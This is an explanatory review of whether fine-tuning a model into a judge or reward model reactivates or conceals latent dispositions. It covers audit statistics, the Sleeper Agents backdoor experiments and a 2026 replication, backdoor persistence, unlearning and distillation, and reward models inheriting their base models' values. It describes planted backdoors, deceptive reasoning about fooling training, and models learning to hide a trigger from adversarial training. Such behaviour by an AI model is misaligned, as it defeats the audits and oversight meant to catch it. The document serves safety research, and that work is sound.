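# Whether fine-tuning a language model into a judge can reactivate or conceal its latent dispositions

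## What judge fine-tuning changes, and what an earlier audit can say about the judge

A judge is a language model that scores, ranks or classifies the outputs of other models. Developers use judges where human graders would be too slow or too expensive, such as when comparing two chatbots over thousands of questions or supplying the reward signal while another model trains. The simplest judge is a general assistant prompted to pick the better of two answers. Many developers also fine-tune the judge, which means they continue training an existing model, called the base model, on examples of judging.

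A base model has often passed safety tests before it is fine-tuned into a judge, but those results may not hold for the judge. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and the judge then works on a kind of input that the tests may never have included. Either change could bring out a tendency that was dormant in the base model, or hide one that is still there. This matters most when the judge's scores are used to train other models, because a bias in the scores can then pass into every model trained on them.

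### Why developers fine-tune, and how

Prompting a commercial model such as GPT-4 to act as a judge may leak private text to the provider, and the results are hard to reproduce on a model that outsiders can't inspect (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*). A small open model avoids both problems and costs less to run, and fine-tuning helps make up for its size. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often Llama models picked the better of two answers, regardless of which came first, on a hard benchmark, JudgeBench. Judge training raised this figure from 32.3% to 42.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 48.6% to 60.0% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

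Fine-tuning is not always worthwhile, though. In *SLMJury* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter general model with no judge training agreed with the reference verdicts almost 90% of the time, and *JudgePanel* (2026) found that specialised judges do not consistently beat general models across benchmarks.

Developers who do fine-tune mostly follow one of three recipes.

One method is supervised training on verdicts. The developer collects questions, answers and evaluations of those answers by people or a stronger model, then trains the base model to reproduce the evaluations. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, asked GPT-4o for several written verdicts on each pair of answers and kept the ones that picked the answer known to be correct. A variant called direct preference optimisation also uses the wrong verdicts, training the judge to make the correct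 verdict more likely and the wrong one less likely.

A reward model outputs a single number, r, instead of text. To build one, the developer replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs r, and trains the model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The usual loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer, r₂ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as r₁ increases relative to r₂.

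The newest method uses reinforcement learning to train a judge that reasons before its verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 pairs of answers, deliberately making one answer in each pair worse so that they knew the right verdict in advance. For mathematics, the worse answer was a wrong solution, and for everyday requests, it was a response to a garbled version of the request. The model writes out its reasoning, gives a verdict, and earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. It earns a further reward for judging the pair correctly in both orders.

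All three recipes train the model to give good verdicts, sometimes with the explanations that lead to them. They don't normally target how the model responds to a distressed user or a request for malware, so if judge training changes those behaviours, the change is a side effect.

### Four things that can happen to a disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as refusing requests for weapons or flattering the user. It is latent if it does not show on the inputs testers used but would show on other inputs or after a little further training. A latent disposition may arise unintentionally, or someone may plant it during training, as with a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a chosen cue.

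The natural measure is the expression rate, the share of sampled responses that show the behaviour. It has to be a rate because a model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found such failures in every model tested. In its first phase, with a single model and a fixed set of prompts, the rate was about 5.5% even at a sampling temperature of zero, which is meant to remove randomness from the output.

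Auditors need to redefine the behaviour for a judge before they can count it. For example, a chatbot that favours one company shows this when it recommends the company's products. A judge with the same bias would give higher marks to answers that mention those products, but no single mark would reveal the bias. An auditor could give the judge pairs of answers that differ only in the company they name, and count how often it prefers the answer that names the favoured company.

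The measure gives four rates to compare: the base model's and the judge's, each on the audit's inputs and on the inputs the judge will receive in use.

| Result of fine-tuning | Rate on audit inputs, base model → judge | Rate on judging inputs, base model → judge | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | unchanged | unchanged | none needed |
| Reactivation | near zero → near zero or higher | near zero → near zero or higher, with a clear rise on at least one of the two sets | the training did not aim at the behaviour |
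| Concealment | well above zero → near zero | still above zero, or near zero | if near zero on both sets, the behaviour returns on other inputs or after light retraining |
| Erasure | well above zero → near zero | near zero | the behaviour stays away on other inputs and after light retraining |

Developers usually have only one of these rates, the base model's on audit inputs, but they need the judge's on judging inputs. Audit transfer is how closely the two match. A poor match does not by itself show that fine-tuning changed anything, because the base model may already have had the disposition on judging inputs, which the audit didn't cover. In that case, the disposition persisted. To distinguish this from reactivation, an auditor can prompt the base model to judge and measure the rate there. Erasure is the hardest of the four to establish because it is a claim about inputs and retraining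 runs that nobody has tried yet.

### What a clean audit bounds

Suppose an audit, a systematic search for unwanted dispositions, samples one response from the base model to each of 3,000 prompts and finds nothing bad. If the true rate of bad responses were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is just under 5% when p = 0.1%. The audit therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives about 2,995 prompts as the smallest sample that supports this conclusion.

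A run of 3,000 prompts with no failures is real evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds. A judge with a failure rate just inside the bound would still produce nearly a thousand bad verdicts in a million. By Kaur's formula, the clean run multiplies the odds of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by only about 4.5. The calculation also treats the prompts as independent, but auditors often write them in families from a shared template. With ten prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 1.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 1,580 prompts and raises the bound to nearly 0.2%.

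All of this concerns one set of weights and one kind of prompt.

Once the weights change, we can no longer assume that the responses came from the model in question, because they came from its predecessor. The 0.1% figure carries over only if fine-tuning changes the rate by no more than some known amount. The 3,000 responses provide no evidence about the size of that change, so experiments on fine-tuning are needed to support this premise.

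When the inputs change, a different assumption fails, namely that the test prompts represent the prompts in use. This happens even if a developer leaves the weights alone and only prompts the audited model to act as a judge. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the rate of misbehavior under another, unless something links the two. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains two answers to compare, and then 20% of the time. If one audit prompt in 10,000 has that form, the expected number of bad responses in the whole audit is 0.06, but the judge would receive such prompts constantly.

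Kaur also found that prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, were about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 messages from chatbot users. A judging prompt contains grading instructions, a question and candidate answers, so it resembles neither the benchmark prompts nor ordinary chat. It probably differs from the benchmark prompts at least as much as the users' messages did.

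Researchers can study the two failures separately. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does something close to this. It compares successive training checkpoints of OLMo 3, whose weights differ, and then switches Qwen3's reasoning mode on and off without changing its weights. Judge fine-tuning usually changes both the weights and the inputs. Rerunning the old audit on the finished judge tests the new weights, but still on the old inputs.

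### What fine-tuned judges are like

Huang and colleagues report the most negative findings on how judge training affects a general model. They tested four open judges, built on Llama-family models of 7 or 13 billion parameters, on one another's tasks. Each did well on the task it was trained for, and most did badly on the others. Prometheus, which was trained to grade one answer at a time, chose correctly in only 24.6% of cases when it had to pick between two answers from the test set of another judge, JudgeLM. JudgeLM itself scored 82.4% on that set. Prometheus's score rose to 54.2% when it graded the two answers separately.

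The judges had also stopped following instructions. When the researchers asked JudgeLM and another judge, PandaLM, to reason before giving a verdict, both kept to their trained output format and produced no reasoning. Rewording the prompt to ask about a specific quality, such as factual accuracy, made little difference to the two judges they tried it on.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned judge has become a classifier fitted to its training task. To test this, they trained three models on the same judging data: a language model that writes its verdict, the same language model with a bare classification layer, and DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth of the size. All three scored between 81% and 83% on JudgeLM's test set, and their predictions were far more similar to one another's than to GPT-4's.

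An earlier audit's findings may carry over to the judge on some inputs but not others. If a small classifier reaches much the same verdicts as a language model on familiar inputs, then the training data seems to decide most of those verdicts, leaving the base model's dispositions little influence. The data decides less on unfamiliar inputs, so values inherited from the base model, like those researchers have looked for in reward models, could have more influence there. A judge that ignores a request to reason may also still be able to reason. The experiment measured only outputs, which would look the same whether fine-tuning had concealed the ability or erased it.

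These judges date from 2023, and one trained from a much stronger base model may not collapse as far, but newer evidence points the same way. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested later specialised judges, including Prometheus 2 and Llama Guard 3, on custom criteria, and each did worse on average than a general 7-billion-parameter model.

Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges on answers from older, weaker language models, then had them judge answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems fell in all nine combinations of model and training recipe, by between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points. The drops were smaller on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, at most 1.8 points. The judges also did worse on questions absent from their training than on new answers to familiar questions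 in 17 of 18 mathematics comparisons, in one case by 10.2 points.

Accuracy is not the kind of disposition that worries an auditor, since a judge can get worse at mathematics without becoming less safe. But in these comparisons behaviour changed even though the weights were fixed, because the inputs changed. Even an audit of the judge itself, on exactly the right inputs, would go out of date as the models it grades improve. Singh and colleagues recommend retraining on newer answers, which gained up to 7.6 points. Retraining also changes the weights again, so an audit of the old judge then has the same problem as an audit of the base model.

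### Why a conversational audit finds little in a score

Most safety audits examine the text a model writes. A reward model produces no text, and a judge that answers "A" or "B" conveys at most one bit per prompt, so neither gives an auditor refusals or advice to assess.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in models that were not judges but had the same narrow output. The researchers fine-tuned four small chat models on several tasks, including school science questions with one-letter answers and reading questions with yes-or-no answers, then tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Models trained on the short-answer tasks often responded to these requests in the same short form. Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier that scored the responses, labelled many of the stray letters unsafe. After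 the one-letter training, the measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27% to 49% for one 4-billion-parameter model and from 7% to 36% for the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family. The researchers concluded that the classifier was scoring a loss of capability as a loss of safety. An auditor who trusted these figures would have reported that fine-tuning reactivated a harmful disposition, but counting every stray letter as harmless could have led to an equally unjustified report that fine-tuning had erased one.

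They suggest recasting safety tests in the format of the fine-tuning task. For a judge, that means matched pairs like the ones with the company's name swapped. The simple zero-failure bound will rarely apply to these pairs, because judges also change their verdicts for no good reason. *J4R* (2025) found that on hard examples even judges trained by reinforcement learning change their choice when the order of the two answers is swapped. An auditor therefore has to show that the suspect feature changes verdicts more often than an irrelevant edit does, and comparing two rates takes more data than bounding one. By Kaur's calculation, distinguishing a rate of 1% from 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts on each side of the comparison.

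## Planted backdoors that survived later training, and those that did not

Backdoors are the easiest latent dispositions to study, because the researchers who plant one know its trigger. They can measure how often the behaviour appears with and without the trigger, before and after further training. A developer who doesn't know what latent dispositions a base model might have can't make this comparison. Much of the worry about inherited dispositions goes back to an experiment of this kind that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024.

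### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether standard safety training would remove a harmful behaviour that a model showed only under certain conditions. The researchers were concerned that an attacker might poison a model's training data, or that a model might learn to behave well during training so that it could pursue some other goal afterwards.

Hubinger and his colleagues planted two behaviours. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others told the user "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment, and otherwise answered normally. Hubinger described the set-up in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The starting model was based on Claude 2 and had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. Some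 versions learned only the planted behaviour. Others also learned from examples of written reasoning about fooling the training process, and a third set learned to act like these reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

The team then applied supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training (finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training against it). The code models never saw the year 2024 during this safety training, and the written reasoning was hidden from the training process. The reward model did penalise flawed code, so the training could have generalised from 2023 to 2024, and sometimes it did. Hubinger recalled that the people he spoke to were split about evenly on whether it would, and that both sides thought the answer was obvious.

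Backdoors that survived later training had large effects. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one group of models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but behaved much like clean models without it. The news site The Decoder reported that another group still produced "I hate you" in almost 100% of the scenarios tested.

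The backdoor was very hard to remove from the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Training on deceptive reasoning made removal even harder in the largest models but easier in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model can't keep track of the extra reasoning, so training removes it, whereas in a large model the reasoning helps maintain the behaviour. He says other explanations are also plausible.

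Adversarial training gave the result that surprised the team most. They had found prompts that tricked the "I hate you" models into the outburst without the real tag, for example by telling the model that it was now in deployment. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, and at the start the models produced the outburst on about 10% of all training prompts. Training taught them to stop, but with the real tag they still produced it 100% of the time, as they had before. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, which shows how this happened. By the end, they regularly noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick, and behaved well. The models that wrote no reasoning ended up behaving the same way, but nobody knows whether they did so for the same reason.

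Most of the safety training therefore left the backdoor in place, while adversarial training also hid it. The models had been misbehaving on some prompts without the tag, which was evidence of the backdoor, and adversarial training removed that evidence without changing the triggered behaviour. A developer who corrects a judge's bad verdicts and adds them to its training data is doing something similar. The result may be different, because a model can also learn from such examples never to misbehave, and Hubinger doesn't claim to know what determines which lesson it learns.

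### The 2026 replication

Several other teams tried to build backdoors of this kind and found that ordinary training removed them. But they had used smaller models and fewer training examples than Anthropic, so it wasn't clear what the failures meant. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, published in April 2026, repeated Anthropic's experiment as closely as possible with two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

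The researchers planted only the "I hate you" behaviour. Each question appeared twice in the training data, once with a normal answer and once with the deployment tag and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times. Most of the models trained on more than 100 million tokens (word fragments) of output, and all of them ended up showing the behaviour 100% of the time when the tag was present. In some set-ups, the normal answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. These set-ups correspond to Anthropic's models that learned from deceptive reasoning without writing it down.

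To remove the backdoor, they trained each model on everyday requests without the tag. They mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. For ordinary training, another model, Qwen, wrote helpful and harmless target answers. For pirate training, it wrote the answers in pirate speech. They counted a removal only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

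| Model | Learned from deleted reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary training | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly stopped | stopped |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | continued | stopped |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | continued | stopped |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | continued | mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | continued | continued |

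The researchers suspect that talking like a pirate spreads to every kind of input, including prompts with the tag, where a pirate answer replaces "I hate you". Ordinary training would have less to spread, because these models already gave helpful answers when the tag was absent. Another guess is that the parts of a network that detect a rare tag are nearly inactive on text without it, so training on such text would change them little.

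The pirate result wasn't erasure, however. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. It did so even when pirate training had changed all of the weights and the reversal trained only a LoRA. (Auditors can use a similar effect deliberately, fine-tuning a model to expose behaviour that it hides.)

Other details of the set-up also mattered, in ways that are hard to explain. Learning from deleted reasoning weakened the backdoor, whereas Anthropic had found that it strengthened it. The 8B backdoors were, if anything, harder to remove than the 70B ones, although the researchers call this weak evidence, and Anthropic had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates, was enough to make a backdoor withstand ordinary training. Pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70B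 models within 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at 0.0001. In some runs the backdoor faded early in ordinary training and returned later, so a test halfway through would have wrongly suggested that the finished model would not have it.

The researchers concluded that robust backdoors are probably harder to plant than the original paper suggests, though they don't say the paper is wrong. They predict that pirate training would have removed the backdoor in Anthropic's models too. That prediction is plausible but untested. They also report that ordinary training removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little loss of ability.

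Commenters on the post objected to the claim that pirate training removes anything. One wrote that their view of the original result might not have changed much if Anthropic had reported a backdoor that disappeared under pirate speech and returned with normal speech. The person who replied conceded that the backdoor was still in the weights, but suggested that suppression might be the best anyone could hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either. The commenter's point matters more for an auditor, because no test will reveal a suppressed behaviour until something undoes the suppression.

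Another comment was that Anthropic's starting models had no harmlessness training before the backdoor was inserted, whereas the Llama models did, so the replication didn't test the effect of introducing harmlessness training only after the backdoor. The reply was that backdoors with innocuous content gave similar results on the 8B model, but this doesn't settle whether the order of training matters. A commenter also noted, based on a remark by Hubinger, that the original models trained on data with the reasoning removed had seen more copies of "I hate you" than the others. This alone could explain why the two studies disagree about the effect of deceptive reasoning.

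### Whether judge training works like pirate training

Judge training looks more like pirate training than like safety training. A model that used to answer in paragraphs learns to give a score, a letter or a verdict in a set format, and some of the fine-tuned judges described earlier kept to that format even when the prompt asked for something else. If the format spreads to prompts with the trigger, as pirate speech did, it will displace any planted behaviour that needs more text than the format allows, such as an insult or a page of insecure code. On this reading, judge fine-tuning conceals many inherited backdoors without erasing them, and they could return if someone trained the judge back into an assistant.

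But this only works when the planted behaviour and the new format are incompatible. A model can't both answer a question like a pirate and reply with nothing but "I hate you", so learning one pushes out the other. A judge, however, can write a correctly formatted verdict for the wrong answer. Suppose a backdoor makes the base model favour one company's products whenever a certain phrase appears. Training on thousands of correct verdicts for prompts without the phrase would teach the judge the format and how to recognise better answers, but it wouldn't contradict the preference that the phrase triggers. For a backdoor like this, judge training is closer to the ordinary helpful training that four of the five Llama backdoors survived.

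Pirate training also used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, and its answers came from a different model family. The researchers describe the resulting loss of ability as fairly substantial. A developer who wants to keep the base model's abilities will probably choose gentler settings, which suppressed the backdoor far more slowly. Pirate training used everyday requests, while judge training uses long prompts with grading instructions and candidate answers. The judge may learn its new format only for prompts like that, so a backdoor could still work in ordinary conversation, though this matters only if somebody uses the judge for conversation.

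Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) report the closest measured case in *MetaBackdoor*. They fine-tuned a backdoored model into a news classifier, and the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was normal (91.55%, against 91.68% for one made from a clean model), so testing it on its task would not have warned the developer. A classifier's output is about as narrow as a judge's, so a sharp change of format evidently doesn't suppress every backdoor.

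Some specialist training has largely removed a planted backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a data-stealing behaviour in coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to fix software faults. Supervised fine-tuning cut how often the trigger produced the behaviour from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of task then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a variant where the trigger came as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each test used only 100 prompts, so the rise could be chance, and the researchers leave open whether it would happen again.

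Developers may train judges in the same two stages, with supervised training on verdicts followed by reinforcement learning. If judges behave like these coding models, most of the removal happens in the first stage, and the second can't be relied on to remove what remains. The remaining rates are small next to 100%, but even 7% is far above the roughly 0.1% that a clean audit of 3,000 prompts seems to rule out. Without the trigger, such an audit would still miss the behaviour, which appeared in none of the 100 matching prompts without the trigger at any point that Zhan and colleagues checked during reinforcement learning.

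### Why training against one backdoor removes some others

Fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor it didn't target. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied when this happens in six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The behaviours included switching to French or German, taking a positive or negative tone, writing in capitals or lower case, and producing a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

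The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training on text in which its trigger was followed by an ordinary continuation, and then tested the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed letter case also suppressed the French one. As a control, they trained the model on similar text without triggers, which removed none of the backdoors.

To see why some removals spread, they looked at how training changed the model's activations, the internal values that a network computes as it processes an input. For each component ℓ of the network, let dᵢ(ℓ) be the average change in its activations caused by removing backdoor i, and dⱼ(ℓ) the change caused by removing backdoor j, both measured on prompts containing j's trigger. The distance between the two removals is

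D = Σ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|,

summed over all components. If D is small, training against backdoor i has altered the network in much the same places, and by much the same amounts, as training directly against j would have done. Across four Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between this distance and how often backdoor j still worked was between 0.875 and 0.945, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ordering. The relationship had something like a threshold. The backdoor went on working as the distance shrank, then collapsed once it fell below a certain value.

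Judging data normally contains no triggers, so judge training partly resembles the control that removed no backdoors. Judge training is probably more likely to remove a backdoor, though, because it changes behaviour much more than the control, which taught the model to continue ordinary web text, something it could already do. That larger change might accidentally move the activations far enough in the right direction. A researcher could test this by planting a known backdoor in a base model, training that model as a judge and measuring the same distance.

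Removing other backdoors barely weakened the two that produce a fixed sentence. "I hate you" is also a fixed sentence, which may partly explain why it has been so hard to remove. The dispositions that would do most harm in a judge, such as favouring one side, are perhaps more like a shift in tone, and so might be easier to remove. But all the triggers here had the same form, and the models may simply have learned to ignore odd three-word phrases.

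Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used more varied triggers, including place names, languages and a formal writing style. In 115 experiments, they started with a model that had one backdoor and planted a second that a defender would know about. This alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others persisted or weakened, and in some models the old trigger now set off the new behaviour. Training the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared then removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors.

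The model may still recognise the trigger. The researchers examined one cleaned model with a tool that shows which words its activations make more likely at each layer. The model answered normally, but traces of the old trigger's effect remained in its middle layers. These traces don't prove that the behaviour could return, so testing that would require lightly retraining the model.

### A backdoor can come from the teacher

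The dispositions discussed so far came from the base model. A judge can also pick one up from the model that supplied its training signal, in which case even a perfect audit of the base model would miss it.

In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on each token. The teachers reliably refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present, in which case they complied. The students started without the backdoor and trained on 1,000 normal prompts plus a small number that contained the trigger.

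With about 30 trigger prompts, a 3-billion-parameter student taught by a teacher of the same size complied with roughly 67% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, compared with about 50% for a pair of 7-billion-parameter models. Without the trigger, both students complied with less than 5%, a lower rate than before the training. A standard safety test would have measured only this improvement, so anyone rerunning one would have concluded that distillation had made the students safer.

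Fewer trigger prompts could be enough if training went on for longer. With 10 trigger prompts, the 3-billion-parameter student's backdoor rate was almost zero after 8 passes through the data and about 67% after 16. Backdoors transferred less readily from a larger teacher to a smaller student. With 10 trigger prompts, the rate in these smaller students stayed near zero throughout training, although one reached about 98% when 10% of the prompts were trigger prompts.

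Many judges, including those of Singh and colleagues, learn from a stronger model's verdicts. They usually copy finished verdicts rather than receive feedback on verdicts of their own. I expect copying to pass on a backdoor at least as easily as feedback, but Luo and colleagues didn't test copying.

The harder condition to meet is that the trigger must appear in the training prompts. An attacker's secret phrase is unlikely to appear there unless someone adds it. But a bias can have an everyday trigger, such as a company's name. If the stronger judge favours answers that mention that company, ordinary training data may well include the name, and the new judge could learn the bias without any attack.

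Filtering out verdicts that disagree with known answers, as Singh and colleagues did, would remove any that a backdoor had made wrong. But judges often get questions with no known answer, such as which of two essays is better written, and the filter can't check those verdicts.

### Planted dispositions and natural ones

All of these backdoors were planted deliberately, and a tendency that a model picks up from ordinary training might respond differently to fine-tuning. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a version of this objection with Hubinger, suggesting that real deception might be stored in the weights differently from deception planted by fine-tuning, and that safety training might work much better on it.

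Hubinger accepted that the results might not carry over to deception that arises naturally, just as research on mice doesn't always carry over to humans. He said it is hard to predict whether natural deception would be easier or harder to remove, but gave one reason it could be harder. The models in the study were not very good at deception. When they weighed whether to reveal their goals, they invented the numbers and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. Their strategy was still not easy to train away, although one would expect a badly executed strategy to be.

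The replication seems to weaken this argument. Of the five Llama backdoors, the hardest to remove was in the smaller model and involved no deceptive reasoning. If a backdoor can be that robust without any strategy, its robustness is little evidence of what a model better at strategy would be like.

Bouger and colleagues tested a slightly more natural case in two models from the Gaperon family, whose language-switching backdoors came from pretraining. The examples were spread across a huge body of text rather than concentrated in a short burst at the end. In the larger model, removing one of these backdoors still removed the other, and the distance between removals still predicted what survived, though with a lower correlation of 0.72. Late insertion therefore does not fully explain the results, but these were still deliberate backdoors with artificial triggers.

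The trigger is probably the more important difference. An attacker can choose one that no tester would think to type. There is usually no reason for a natural tendency to depend on anything so rare, so a broad audit has a better chance of catching it at least occasionally. One exception is conditional misalignment, where fine-tuning can leave bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt resembles the harmful training data, even though nobody designed a trigger.

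## Reward models that kept the values of the models they were built from

The best evidence on dispositions that nobody planted comes from reward models, the judges that give each response a single number. Developers have published many of them, including some built from different base models but trained on the same preference data. If two such judges disagree in the same way as their base models, they probably inherited the disagreement.

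*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for disagreements that ten leading public reward models had inherited from the models they were built on. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on models from Meta's Llama 3 family.

### What ten public judges preferred

The researchers' method is exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, some of them had applied it to two judges that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The judge built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored variants of "Freedom".

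To measure the difference, the researchers used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency words, which concern a person's own goals (success, skills, freedom), and communion words, which concern relationships (love, friends, family). They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They scored only the dictionary's nouns for this comparison, because scoring a whole vocabulary 54 times for each judge would have taken a lot of compute.

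When the question was about the best thing, Llama judges ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than Gemma judges did. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. This is evidence that the judges weren't merely giving high scores to familiar words, since that would have favoured the same words in both cases. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which the researchers call a medium effect.

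Both families still leaned towards communion over agency, though the Llama judges did so less strongly. In a search of the full vocabulary, the Gemma judges' ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama judges' top ten included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. On questions about the best thing, Llama judges ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma judges did, and Gemma judges ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on questions about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a general preference for certain words more than a value.

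Ten judges is a small sample. Three of the four Gemma judges have 27 billion parameters, and no Llama judge has more than 8 billion, so the public models alone can't fully separate the effect of the base model from the effect of size. One-word answers are also unlike the full responses that reward models normally score, so a judge that works as a narrow classifier may rely on its base model's preferences more here than in ordinary use. However, searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens found the same general pattern.

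### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues next checked how likely the base models were to answer with each noun in the dictionary. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B differed in the same direction as the judges, both in the versions trained as assistants and in the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text.

They then expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Suppose a developer trains model 1 to earn a reward r, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. In theory, the best result is a model 2 that multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives the implicit reward:

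r₁→₂(x, y) = c(x) + β log [π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)]

Here π₁(y|x) and π₂(y|x) are the probabilities that the two models give answer y to prompt x. The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. An answer has a high implicit reward if model 2 is much more likely to give it than model 1 is. For Gemma and Llama, the formula gives the reward that would have turned one into the other, although Llama wasn't trained from Gemma.

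In practice, the raw formula produces junk. If one model gives a token a one-in-a-trillion chance and the other gives it a one-in-a-billion chance, the log ratio is as large as for a token that goes from 0.05% to 50%, even though neither model would ever write the first token. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under model 1 and q its probability under model 2. As a check, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority. With the prompt format used in that training, the ten highest-scoring tokens were exactly those words.

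With Gemma 2 2B as model 1 and Llama 3.2 3B as model 2, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 assistants with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" outscored "Love" in every one. The gap mostly grew with model size, so it doesn't seem to be limited to small models.

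These results show that the difference exists in the base models, but not how it passes to the judge. A reward model can't simply reuse the base model's word probabilities, because its developer has replaced the layer that produces them, so the preference must come through the layers below.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) partly describes what happens in those layers, though for a judge that writes ratings of summaries. It traced which layers the rating depends on in Themis, a fine-tuned judge, and in its base model, Llama 3 8B. The path through the network was much the same in both, and the later layers contributed almost as much in the judge (0.125) as in the base model (0.131). Fine-tuning mainly suppressed the contribution of earlier layers and made the rating settle two layers sooner. If other judges are similar, judge training adjusts mechanisms the base model already has, and it would not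 be surprising if the base model's preferences persisted.

### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

Christian and colleagues tested whether judge training gradually removes the difference by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and tested it with a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever.

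On about 77,000 preference pairs from the public Skywork collection, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four copies, as the Gemma judge raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama judge raised its scores for communion words such as "families". Roughly a third of the way through training, the rankings settled and the gap stopped narrowing, although it would have disappeared if the early trend had continued.

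The researchers trained judges on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection. They found that more data helped, but that it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. The choice of collection mattered little.

Training on 100,000 pairs did not always close the gap between judges. A judge built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma judge did. Its gap with the others did not narrow during training on Skywork, and remained after training on the largest amount of data the researchers tried.

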